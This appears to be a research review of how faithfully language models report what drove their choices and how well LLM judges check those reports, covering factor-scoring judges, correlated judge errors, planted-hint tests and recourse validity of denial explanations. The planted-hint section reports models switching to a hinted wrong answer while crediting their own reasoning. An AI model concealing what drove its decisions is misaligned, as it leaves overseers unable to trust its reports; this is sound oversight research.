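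The judge never reads the explanation, so a well-written one can't persuade it. The judge also has no text by the other model to favour, so the usual concern about judges preferring their own writing hardly applies. But because the judge works without the explanation, a mismatch between its driver and the self-report is informative only if separate evidence shows that the judge's driver is usually right. Freedman and Toni compare both the judge and the self-report with the inferred driver, rather than with each other.

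### Scores for differences that don't exist

In the drug example, the judge gave durability a score of 0.3 even though the drugs tie on it. The prompt asks how decisive the *difference* in durability is, and there is no difference, so the score should have been 0. Freedman and Toni checked how often their judges made this mistake:

| Judge settings | Tied factors with a score above zero |
|---|---|
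| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, all thinking | 0.12% to 0.42% |
| GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B without thinking, Ministral-3-14B with thinking | 87.49% to 88.62% |

Turning on thinking nearly eliminated the mistake for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, but Ministral-3-14B still made it with thinking on.

The likely explanation is that "decisive" has two meanings. Durability can be an important property of drugs in general and still be irrelevant to a choice between two equally durable ones. Researchers who study human decisions call these global and local importance, terms that *Attribute value functions as global interpretations of attribute importance* credits to Goldstein (1990). In the second group of settings, tied factors scored about 0.3 on average and the others about 0.6. The judges therefore took some account of the specific case, but Freedman and Toni conclude that the scores mix the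 two kinds of importance.

They add that this doesn't affect their headline results, because a tied factor gets a sign of zero and drops out of the calculation whatever its score. That is true of the tied factors, but ties are also the only cases where the right score is known in advance, so they are a useful test of whether the judge is following the instruction. If a judge gives 0.3 to a difference that doesn't exist, some of the 0.7 it gives to a real difference may also reflect the factor's general importance, and the sign step doesn't remove that part.

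This could explain the whole mismatch in the drug example. Suppose the judge's scores reflect only general importance, so that safety would get 0.7 however far apart the drugs were. The scores would then need to be multiplied by the number of levels between the drugs, like the regression's coefficients. Efficacy would count for +0.8, safety for −1.4 and adherence for +0.4. The total would be −0.2, so the judge would pick B with safety as the driver, as the behavioural model did. The mismatch would then come from combining the scores wrongly rather than from the judge's priorities.

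But if the scores already account for the size of the gap, multiplying them by the gap would count it twice. A researcher can't tell from a single score whether it does, but could find out by changing the safety gap from one level to two, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the safety score goes up. Near-zero scores for ties aren't enough evidence, because a judge could recognise ties correctly and still score every real difference by the factor's general importance.

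General importance can also distort the judge's choice when it adds the same amount to every factor's score. If each factor gets 0.3 just for being on the list, a drug that is better on two factors gains 0.6 and a drug that is better on one gains 0.3. This pushes the judge towards whichever drug has more advantages, however small they are. The driver would stay the same, since adding an equal amount to every score doesn't change which one is largest. The driver could change if generally important factors such as efficacy got a larger boost than the others.

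People make much the same mistake. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) tested whether people give a factor more weight when the options differ more on it. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes one of the tasks, in which people weighed differences in salary against differences in holiday for a job. The salary range was always $25,000 to $35,000, while the holiday range was either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25 days. The second holiday range is twice as wide, so it should have counted for about twice as much. When people simply assigned importance weights, they gave the wider range no extra weight. Baron cites the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who called this kind of insensitivity "the most common critical mistake".

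Freedman and Toni's judge prompt asks for a direct importance score for each factor, which resembles the task on which people did worst. *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, by Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues, reviews the ten most common ways of measuring how important attributes are to people. It finds that these methods lack validity, partly because they measure different dimensions of importance.

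People in Fischer's study did better when they had to compare specific differences, for instance by judging that the step from 5 to 25 days of holiday is worth a fifth of the step from $25,000 to $35,000. A judge prompt could likewise ask how a move from low to high safety compares with one extra level of efficacy. It is unclear whether this would help a language model, and the choice of comparison would matter. When people in the study traded one factor off against another, they gave the most important factor more weight than they did with either direct ratings or these comparisons.

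## How often do the judge and the self-report name the inferred driver?

Across the drugs, policy and software themes, Freedman and Toni found that a model's self-report matched the inferred driver in 61.0% of cases (95% CI 59.7% to 62.4%), and the driver identified by a factor-scoring judge matched it in 61.3% (95% CI 59.9% to 62.8%). Both figures barely change under the two more flexible behavioural models.

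The regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, so it was better at predicting what they chose than which factor they would name. Some of that gap is expected, because there are two options but four factors. But the judges weren't picking factors at random. In the two control themes, they named the irrelevant factor as the driver in only 1.1% to 1.3% of cases.

### Results by theme and model

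| Theme | Self-report matches | Judge matches |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 57.4% | 63.3% |
| Policy | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| Software | 55.9% | 54.1% |

On the drugs theme, the judge names the inferred driver clearly more often than the self-report does. On the other two themes, the self-report names it slightly more often, by margins small enough to be noise.

Individual models differ much more. For GPT-5-mini without thinking on the drugs theme, the judge matched the inferred driver in 78.7% of cases, and the self-report matched it in 66.5%. For Qwen3-14B without thinking on the policy theme, the judge matched it in 46.0% and the self-report in 70.3%. Which method looks better therefore depends on the combination of model and theme a researcher tests.

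The next table averages each model's results over the three themes. The last column gives the share of the model's choices that the regression predicted, which affects how to interpret the other two columns.

| Model and setting | Self-report matches | Judge matches | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, non-thinking | 69.5% | 73.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, thinking | 78.2% | 72.5% | 85.5% |
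| GPT-5-nano, non-thinking | 47.8% | 42.1% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, thinking | 63.5% | 63.9% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, non-thinking | 60.3% | 45.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 69.0% | 67.7% | 81.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B, non-thinking | 56.3% | 62.8% | 77.1% |
| Ministral-3-14B, thinking | 43.6% | 62.7% | 65.3% |

The judge did better than the self-report in 12 of the 24 combinations of three themes, four models and two settings. Those 12 include all six combinations for Ministral-3-14B. Without Ministral, the self-reports average 64.7% and the judges 60.9%, so the overall tie depends quite heavily on one model.

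Thinking helped GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B most, and it helped their judges more than their self-reports. It made almost no difference to the other two judges. The non-thinking Qwen judge was also one of those that gave scores to tied factors, but that mistake may not explain its poor results. GPT-5-mini made the same mistake without thinking, and its judge was the best of the eight, so a judge can apparently get the ties wrong and still rank the real differences well.

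Asking repeatedly doesn't seem to help either. Freedman and Toni also took the most common answer among the 12 for each problem. The regression's prediction matched the most common choice 87.0% of the time, up from 80.4% for single answers. But the most common self-report matched the inferred driver in only 57.2% of problems, and the judge's most common driver matched it in 56.4%. Both intervals are wide (roughly 48% to 64%), so these results aren't evidence that voting lowers the match rate. They do suggest that many of the mismatches are systematic, since a majority vote would remove errors from random variation between runs.

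In the six-factor hospital theme, the judge did worse than the self-report for both models:

| Model (non-thinking) | Self-report matches | Judge matches | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 64.4% | 60.0% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.0% | 43.3% | 89.0% |

Naming the top factor is harder with six factors than with four, but this affects both methods, so it doesn't explain why the judge trails the self-report. Qwen's choices were more predictable than the other model's, but its self-reports were less accurate, so a model with very regular priorities may still be bad at naming them.

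### A different choice counts as a wrong reason

The headline figures depend on a scoring rule that counts some accurate self-reports as misses. As the earlier drug example showed, when a model chooses an option the regression didn't predict, its self-report counts as a miss even if it correctly names the model's strongest reason, because the inferred driver belongs to the predicted option.

The regression predicts the wrong option in 19.6% of cases, and nearly all of these will count as misses. The exceptions are odd answers in which the model picks one drug but names an advantage of the other. Self-reports missed in 39.0% of cases, so the regression's wrong predictions could account for about half of the misses. If all of those predictions led to misses, every match comes from the other 80.4% of cases, and the self-reports' accuracy there is 0.610 / 0.804, or about 76%.

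The same correction separates two kinds of low score:

- Ministral-3-14B with thinking matched in 42.0% of drug cases, but the regression predicted only 65.2% of its choices there. The corrected figure is about 64%, so much of its poor score comes from the regression.
- GPT-5-nano without thinking matched in 36.8% of software cases, and the regression predicted 86.5% of its choices. The corrected figure is still only about 43%, so in this case the self-reports themselves look poor.

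At the other end, GPT-5-mini with thinking goes from 85.2% to about 96% on policy.

No such correction exists for the judge, because the driver it names can favour either option. The target and the judge's prompt depend only on the problem, so the judge's score doesn't drop when the model happens to choose differently on one run. But the judge can name a factor that favours the option the regression didn't predict, and that always counts as a miss.

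### How well would guessing do?

Although there are four factors, the chance level is above 25% for both methods because ties rule some factors out. A self-report also almost always names an advantage of the chosen option, which rules out more.

The following illustrative calculation assumes that every level is equally likely and, like the benchmark, keeps only pairs in which each drug is better on at least one factor. It compares two guessers. The first names a random advantage of the drug the regression predicts, taken here to be the drug with more advantages. The second, like a judge with random scores, names a random factor on which the drugs differ.

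| Advantages on each side | Share of problems | First guesser is right | Second guesser is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, two ties | 24% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 and 1, one tie | 48% | 50% | 33% |
| 2 and 2 | 12% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 and 1 | 16% | 33% | 25% |
| All problems | 100% | 59% | 35% |

The 59% for guessing is a minimum, because guessing is easier when the chosen drug has fewer advantages. In about a quarter of the problems, it has only one, so the model can hardly name the wrong one. The 76% accuracy on the cases where the choices agree is therefore better than guessing, but by less than it seems.

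The judge's 61.3% should be compared with 35%. Its task is harder because it isn't told which option to explain, and by this measure it does quite well. Equal headline scores therefore don't mean that the two methods are equally good at ranking factors.

### Close calls and clear ones

A mismatch means little when two factors contributed almost equally to a choice. Freedman and Toni therefore sorted the cases by margin, the gap between the two largest contributions, and compared the lowest and highest quarters. For this analysis they defined the driver relative to the option the model chose.

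| | Lowest-margin quarter | Highest-margin quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report names another factor | 42.0% | 11.0% |
| Judge names another factor | 55.3% | 18.8% |

Many of the mismatches are therefore close calls, where a reasonable person might accept either factor as the main reason. When one factor clearly stood out, the self-report named it 89% of the time. Part of this improvement is automatic, though. When the chosen drug has only one advantage, the main reason is easy to name, and the margin tends to be wide because the runner-up factor contributes nothing.

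The remaining 11% are harder to excuse because the behavioural model has one clear driver and the model names a different factor. Occlusion tests on mismatches in three settings also supported the inferred driver over the factor the model named.

The judge and the self-report tie in the headline result, but here the self-report is ahead by 13.3 percentage points in the lowest quarter and 7.8 in the highest. The change of definition probably explains much of this lead, because the driver now depends on the model's actual choice, which the judge never sees. In the earlier example of 12 answers split seven to five, all 12 self-reports can be right, but a judge that always names the same driver can be right at most seven times.

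These results suggest the self-report is a better guide than the judge to why the model made a particular choice. They don't show that the judge is worse at ranking factors, because if it were shown the model's choice, it could consider only the factors that favour that choice.

The margin results also help resolve an inconsistency in the study. The notes to the main results define the driver by the model's actual choice, but an appendix reports the same 61.0% and defines the driver by the predicted choice. If the notes were right, 39.0% of self-reports would miss under the definition used for the margins. The two middle quarters would then have to average 51.5% misses, more than the 42.0% in the closest cases. That would be very strange, so the appendix is probably right. The hospital results carry the same note as the main ones, so their definition is uncertain. If they define the driver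 by the actual choice, that would help explain why the judge trails there.

### What a disagreement tells an overseer

An overseer usually has no inferred driver to check a self-report against, so in practice it matters how much they learn when the judge and the self-report name different factors.

The answer depends on how often the judge and the self-report are wrong together. Freedman and Toni report how often each method misses, but not how often both miss on the same case or name the same wrong factor. No later work appears to have published these figures for a factor-scoring judge either. The numbers below are therefore illustrative, based on the headline match rates and some assumptions.

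Suppose that the errors are independent, so that a wrong self-report makes a wrong judge neither more nor less likely. Out of 1,000 decisions, we would expect:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report right | 374 | 236 |
| Self-report wrong | 239 | 151 |

Suppose also that the judge and the self-report name the same wrong factor in about half of the 151 cases where both are wrong. They then agree in 449 cases (374 + 75), and the self-report is right in 374 of them, or 83%. They disagree in 551 cases (236 + 239 + 76), and the self-report is wrong in 315 of them, or 57%.

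Before seeing the judge's answer, the overseer had a 61% chance that the self-report was right. Agreement raises this to 83%, a useful gain. Disagreement raises the chance that the self-report is wrong from 39% to only 57%. Investigating every disagreement would mean checking more than half of all decisions. It would catch 81% of the wrong self-reports, with about three false alarms for every four errors caught.

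When the judge and the self-report disagree, the overseer also has no reason to prefer the judge's answer. In the 551 disagreements, the judge is right 239 times, the self-report is right 236 times, and both are wrong 76 times. The overseer would need another test, such as occlusion, to find out which answer, if either, is right.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, as many as there are wrong factors in a four-factor problem. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors were random. Half is therefore a plausible guess for two different models, but it may be too low for one model queried twice.

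Independence is the less certain assumption. Both methods do worse on close calls, so they will tend to fail on the same cases. Both may also rely on common sense about what matters in a drug. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a control for this in the experiments by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to make choices using random weights. These models' reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from off-the-shelf models, which could rely only on common sense, correlated at 0.10 and −0.01. Freedman and Toni's benchmark did not randomise the model's priorities, so if common sense favours efficacy, the judge and the self-report may both name it even when another factor decided the case.

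To estimate roughly how much shared errors matter, we borrow a figure from a different judging task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges decide which of two answers was better and compared the decisions with trusted labels. The errors of three frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the models err on exactly the same cases. The second row below combines that correlation with the 60% from Kim and colleagues.

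| Assumed overlap | Disagreements per 1,000 decisions | Self-report right when they agree | Self-report wrong when they disagree | Wrong self-reports flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, same wrong factor in half | 551 | 83% | 57% | 81% |
| Error correlation 0.56, same wrong factor in 60% | 323 | 75% | 68% | 56% |
| Errors coincide completely | 0 | 61% | – | 0% |

In the second row, disagreements are rarer and each one is more telling, but the judge misses nearly half of the wrong self-reports. In the last row the judge flags nothing, and agreement leaves the overseer exactly where they started. (This row treats the two accuracies as equal, which they nearly are.)

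The overlap would be easy to calculate from the paired answers. Until someone does, high agreement between a model's reasons and the judge's could mean that both are usually right or that both make the same mistakes.

### Would a stronger or unrelated judge do better?

The judges in this study were small models from 2025, and each scored decisions made by the same model. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a frontier model, or a model from another company, would perform as the judge. Nobody appears to have published a replication with either kind of judge, so the evidence on them comes from related tasks.

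*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models know more about their own behaviour than outsiders do. It measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, across nine evaluations, and asked them to predict these rates for different conditions, such as different academic subjects. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at only 0.24. The average of other models' predictions about *themselves* correlated better with that model's behaviour, at 0.35.

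They also gave Claude Sonnet 4 a record of each model's past behaviour and had it predict the rest. Its predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.28, compared with 0.19 for models given their own records. An outside judge might therefore be at little disadvantage, at least when it has such a record, but Freedman and Toni's judge has none. Using a frontier model may not improve self-reports much, since Blandfort and Pawar detected no advantage over smaller models.

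However, this study concerns how often a model does something, and a model could predict that poorly and still know why it chose drug B. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports contrary evidence. Its predictor did better when given a model's own explanation than when given one from a different family's model that had chosen the same answer. An unrelated judge might lack some of the knowledge behind that advantage.

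The judge might also score by its own priorities. *JudgeProfile* gave all the judges the same reading of the texts, and their weights still differed (the weights correlated at 0.575).

An unrelated judge's errors may overlap less with the self-report's, but choosing a judge from another company isn't enough. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, and 0.40 between judges from Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even after accounting for the company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' errors become more similar as their capability increases.

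A frontier judge may therefore be a better second opinion on a small model than on another frontier model. This is a guess based on judging tasks with known right answers, and it doesn't show whether the driver the judge names would be correct. A direct test would keep Freedman and Toni's choices and inferred drivers, replace only the judge, and report both the match rate and the overlap of errors.

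Stronger models don't report their own priorities reliably either. *Necessary or Sufficient?* tested models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing the order in which each model listed its factors with the factors' measured effects. The average correlation ranged from 0.014 to 0.755, depending on the model, task and measure.

Even a perfect ranking would cover only the factors listed for ranking. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compared the reasons models gave for choosing hotels with the effect of each attribute on their choices. The two rankings of attributes agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.85. But a hotel's position in the list of hotels accounted for 4.1% of the total measured influence and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) found a similar gap for doctors. Gender accounted for 3.0%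 of the influence and ethnicity for 3.5%, and each appeared in at most 0.03% of the reasons.

Influences this small would rarely be the main driver of a decision, but they could change the outcome of a close one. In Freedman and Toni's benchmark, neither the self-report prompt nor the judge prompt lists the order of the options as a possible answer. If the order did decide a particular case, the judge and the self-report could both name safety and be wrong. The regression would also attribute the decision to one of the four listed factors.

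## Does it matter what question the judge is asked about an explanation?

Disclosure judges and explanation-rating judges see the model's explanation, unlike the judge in Freedman and Toni's study, so the researcher has to decide what to ask them about it. Two questions that sound almost the same can produce very different results for the same text.

### Mention or dependence?

Young demonstrated this with the planted-hint test, using the 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. Young classified every chain of thought in three ways:

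1. A keyword search looked for phrases such as "professor said" or "answer key database". A single match was enough to count the text as faithful.
2. A pipeline ran the same search, then sent the texts without a match to a panel of three LLM judges, which decided by majority vote.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every text by itself.

The keyword search gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%, all for the same texts. (The 74.4% is doubtful. Young also gives the keyword results for each hint, and those average about 82%. If they are right, the panel added almost nothing to the keyword search.)

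The keyword search checks for *mention*, meaning any reference to the hint in the text, while Sonnet is instructed to check for *dependence*, meaning that the text gives the hint as a reason for the answer. If the model brings up the hint only to dismiss it, question it or check it independently, Sonnet has to answer no. One of Young's examples shows mention without dependence. The model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B.

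The panel had the same instructions as Sonnet, but it only saw texts that the keyword search had missed. The pipeline is therefore mostly a test of mention, and its results differ most from Sonnet's when the hint is a professor's opinion:

| Hint | Faithful by pipeline | Faithful by Sonnet | Cases faithful by pipeline only | Cases faithful by Sonnet only | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
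| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| A tag with the answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| The grading system's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

In 883 of the 885 disagreements about the professor, the text was judged to mention the professor but not to give the professor as a reason. This pattern follows from the two definitions, because a text can mention the professor without giving the professor as a reason, but not the other way around. Random mistakes would have gone in both directions.

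The two methods agreed on 56.5% of these cases, but the pipeline labelled nearly every text faithful, so chance alone would produce about 53.7% agreement. The kappa is therefore 0.06.

The exception is the answer-key tag, where Sonnet was the more generous of the two. Young's example is a model that picks the option most consistent with the "expected format". No keyword matches, but Sonnet treats the phrase as an indirect reference to the tag. That may be right, but the phrase is vague and could be unrelated to the tag.

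The choice of method also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the pipeline (98.9%) and seventh by Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.67, and with only 12 models its confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. Outside the very top and bottom, the relative rankings don't seem stable, although Young describes them that way in *Lie to Me*, which uses the same data.

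Much of Qwen's fall comes from the professor hint. Sonnet found dependence in only 24.2% of Qwen's professor-hint cases, compared with 96.4% of its grading-system cases. A single faithfulness rate for Qwen would depend mostly on the mix of hints and the definition of faithfulness.

### Which question should a researcher ask?

Young doesn't claim that any of the three methods is the correct one, and had no human labels to compare them with. Human labels would show how well a judge applies a definition, but not whether it is the right definition to use. In Zaman and Srivastava's tests, GPT-4o matched the human labels 87% of the time and gpt-oss-20b matched them 80% of the time. The gap was much wider when a judge found that a text explicitly credits the hint. The labels agreed with 80% of these verdicts from GPT-4o, but only 36% of those from gpt-oss-20b.

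The right question depends on the purpose of the check. If an overseer only wants a warning that a professor's opinion was in the prompt, the judge can ask whether the explanation mentions it. If the goal is to check whether the explanation names what drove the decision, it is better to ask whether the explanation says the answer depended on that opinion. If the professor's opinion changed the model's answer but the model attributes the answer to its own chemistry reasoning, it has named the wrong driver, even if it also mentioned the professor.

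The dependence question has its own problem, because a judge that reads "I also arrive at B" can't tell a real calculation from a rationalisation. Young's instructions treat such a text as not depending on the hint, yet these cases are in the sample because the answer changed to match the hint. So a "no" from Sonnet could mean that the text concealed the hint's influence, or that the model worked out the answer for itself. The first seems more likely, because the hinted answer was wrong.

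I would rather see the two answers reported separately than as a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, which Young recommends. A range suggests uncertainty about one quantity, and these figures answer different questions. With the professor hint, about 54% of the texts gave the professor's opinion as a reason, another 43% mentioned it without giving it as a reason, and fewer than 3% did neither. The models often mentioned the opinion and then credited something else.

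Recent studies still ask their judges different questions, so a rate of 60% would mean something different in each. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells its judge to look for any reference to a professor, so a mention is enough. *CRoS* (2026) requires the text to acknowledge explicitly that the hint influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) is stricter still and requires the model to state a commitment to act on the cue.

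Even with the same wording, results can depend on which model is the judge. In the last of these studies, two judges used the same rubrics, and GPT-5.6-Luna found more stated commitments than Claude Haiku 4.5 did for every model tested.

Young's comparison can't isolate the effect of the question's wording, because the keyword search and the LLM are different tools and were used to answer different questions. A cleaner test would be to ask the same judge several questions about the same explanation and compare its answers with a known truth.

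### A true reason that doesn't help

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* does this for explanations of denied requests. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough for a denial under the federal rules.

Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, gets the rules and the application and has to explain the denial. Its explanation, which cites only the assets, is true and refers to the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be denied again because of the home.

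The missing property is *recourse validity*. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites could reverse the decision, without changing what the person is asking for. To compute this, the study first finds every *reason* for the denial, meaning a set of facts that is enough for a denial by itself and has no smaller part that would be enough. If C is the set of cited facts, leaving out the request itself, the explanation gives recourse exactly when:

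C ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R

The explanation has to cite at least one fact from every reason. If it cites no fact from one of the reasons, that reason still forces a denial however the person changes the cited facts. If it cites a fact from every reason, the uncited facts can't force a denial by themselves, so some change to the cited facts must lead to approval.

The housing case has two reasons, {assets} and {home}. Gemma's explanation fails because it cites only the assets. An explanation that cites both would pass.

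An explanation that gives only one correct reason can still pass if the reasons share a condition. Suppose a system refuses to let someone edit a file for two reasons: (1) the user isn't a maintainer and the file is locked, and (2) the user isn't a maintainer and the branch is protected. An explanation that gives only the first reason in full still passes, because making the user a maintainer would remove both reasons.

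Overlap like this was rare in the seven rule systems the study tested, which cover software access, food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of them, at least 95% of the denials with several reasons had no single correct reason that gave recourse, counting only reasons that remain when the request stays the same.

The study collected explanations from 20 models and compared a simple correctness check with the exact answer on whether each explanation gave recourse. The check, which needs no judge, is whether the explanation names a reason that the rules applied. For denials with one reason, the check predicted recourse well, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the smaller open models. For denials with several reasons, the AUROC was 0.49, so even a judge that never made a mistake about correctness would do no better than chance at finding explanations that don't give recourse.

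### Three questions for the same judge

Three LLM judges then each rated 2,800 explanations of denials that had several reasons. Each judge saw the policy and gave the two ratings described earlier (whether the reasons are true, and whether changing exactly the cited facts would reverse the denial), plus a third for the explanation's overall quality. The table shows how well each rating separated explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't.

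| Judge | Share rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, true reasons | AUROC, would acting on it work | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, changing the question raises the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.97, with the same judge, explanation and policy. To answer the second question in the housing case, the judge has to apply the rules again with the assets under the limit, and the family is still ineligible because of the home. It can answer the first question without looking at the home.

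A judge that gives the housing explanation a 5 for giving true reasons has answered correctly, so the low AUROC doesn't necessarily mean the judge was wrong. But the judges were also lenient, and their ratings for true reasons barely tracked whether the explanation named a reason that the rules had applied (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). A researcher who relied on this question would pass most explanations and learn little about either property.

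Judges have trouble with omissions in other studies too. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) tested 17 existing evaluators on incomplete justifications of decisions made under written rules, and the best had an AUROC of only about 0.58. *C2-Faith* (2026) removed parts of reasoning traces and found that judges consistently overestimated how complete the remaining text was. Both results give reason to doubt that asking a judge for a general assessment will reveal what an explanation leaves out, though neither shows that asking about outcomes would have fixed the problem.

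The better question didn't help every judge equally. With it, Qwen3.8-27B reached an AUROC of only 0.67. Counting the facts in an explanation gave 0.75 on a larger set of explanations for the same denials, so a researcher might have done better without a judge. The researcher could not have learned this from the question's wording and would have needed the exact answers to see it.

Even the exact answers are lenient, because recourse validity only requires that *some* change to the cited facts would work. An explanation can cite the right fact and recommend the wrong change. In a further test, three models had to tell the person exactly what to change. When run through the rules, their advice worked as written in 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% of the same explanations had recourse validity. A judge that predicts recourse validity almost perfectly could therefore still approve advice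 that fails. An overseer who cares about the advice itself has to ask the judge about the specific change the explanation recommends.

### One rating can leak into the next

In the table, the vague question about overall quality did surprisingly well. With GPT-6 Luna, it did almost as well as the precise question about the outcome (0.95 against 0.97), and with the other two judges it did better. These results don't necessarily mean that a researcher can just ask whether an explanation is good.

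But the judge gave all three ratings in one response, and the quality rating came straight after the outcome rating. The study therefore took 700 explanations that Luna had already rated and put each question in a separate call. The AUROC for the outcome question hardly changed, from 0.96 to 0.97. For quality it fell from 0.94 to 0.89, so part of the quality rating's earlier performance had come from following the outcome question.

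A likely reason is that Luna's context already contains the outcome question and its own answer when it produces the quality score. If Luna has given an explanation a 1 for "would acting on it work", it is likely to give that explanation a lower quality score than it otherwise would have. Here the first rating's influence made the second more accurate, but a bad first rating could presumably make the next one worse.

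An AUROC of 0.89 is still good for such a vague question. This may be because a judge asked about quality rewards fuller explanations, which are more likely to mention every reason for the decision. In that case, the quality rating would stop working if a model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts. The study didn't test this, and it repeated the ratings in separate calls for only one judge.

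The leak resembles the halo effect in human rating, where a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its LLM judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs. LLMs aren't obviously more prone to the halo effect than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the effect in essay scores as a leftover correlation between traits. On one set of essays, the median was 0.19 for LLM judges, while two trained human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the median was 0.37 for the LLM judges, while the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59.

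### What carries over to a model's own decisions

The 0.97 depends on the judge having written decision rules, which an overseer checking a self-report doesn't have. In the recourse study, a rule system made every decision, and the judge's prompt included the rules, so the judge could work out what would happen if the facts changed. There are no written rules for the drug choice. If an overseer asked whether the model would still pick drug B with safety set to medium for both drugs, the judge would have to guess how much weight the model gives to safety.

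One result suggests that the rules matter a lot. When Gemma-4-31B wrote its explanations without seeing the policy, the share that gave recourse fell from 97% to 58%, and on the housing cases it fell from 100% to 15%. Smaller models had mixed results, and some did better without the policy. The result is about writing explanations, but a judge has to reason about the same rules to answer the outcome question.

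A language model's decisions are also less predictable than those of the rule systems, because its choice can change from one run to the next. The rule systems always give the same decision for the same facts, so changing the cited facts either reverses a denial or doesn't. In the earlier worked example, neutralising safety raised the language model's chance of choosing drug A from 43% to 89%. The right answer to "would the model now choose A?" is then "probably", and a judge that says yes will be wrong about one time in nine even if it understands the model perfectly.

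The weakness of the correctness question carries over to self-reports, where it is probably worse. Gemma's housing explanation at least named something sufficient for the denial, while a self-report may name a factor that had no effect on the choice. "Is this reason correct?" can mean either "Is this true of the drug?" or "Did this drive the decision?", and a judge that only has information about the drug will tend to answer whether the reason is true of the drug.

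The distinction between mention and dependence carries over directly, since Young's cases were decisions by language models. Asking each question in a separate call also seems sensible for any judge, because the leak comes from how the judge produces its ratings and doesn't depend on housing rules.

The request for an explanation needs to be worded as carefully as the question to the judge. In the recourse study, adding one sentence that told the model to name every rule behind the denial raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for each of the 14 open models that had started below 90%. Asking three of the models what the person should change made almost no difference. Freedman and Toni ask for the single most important factor, so a model that gave efficacy and safety nearly equal weight can't report that, and a judge can't recover it from the answer, whatever question the judge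 is asked.

Coefficients from a fitted behavioural model could replace the missing rules, but an overseer could then use them to calculate the effect of setting safety to medium, so the judge's opinion would add nothing. An LLM would still be useful for reading free text. The recourse study used Qwen3-14B to list the facts each explanation cited, then applied the rules to determine whether changing those facts could work. This method's verdicts matched one author's hand labels on 95% of 200 explanations.

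## How stable and how biased are judges' scores?

Even with a well-worded question, a judge may give a different score when asked again, and two judges may disagree. Judges that give the same score every time and agree with each other can still be wrong, so repeatability, agreement between judges and accuracy need separate tests. For example, if two factor-scoring judges answered "safety" to every drug problem, both would be perfectly repeatable and they would agree perfectly, but they would be right only when safety drove the model's decision.

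### Asking the same judge 12 times

Freedman and Toni measured repeatability by comparing every possible pair of the 12 answers they had for each problem and counting how often the two matched. For example, if a judge's answer is safety ten times and efficacy twice, 46 of the 66 pairs match, or about 70%.

| | Two answers match | Most common answer matches the behavioural model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choice | 73.3% | 87.0% |
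| Judge's choice | 83.8% | 73.8% |
| Self-reported factor | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Judge's driver | 68.7% | 56.4% |

The judge was more repeatable than the model's direct answers on both choices and factors. But its most common driver was right no more often than the most common self-report, and its most common choice matched the behavioural model less often. (The comparison of choices favours the model, because Freedman and Toni fitted the regression to the model's own choices.)

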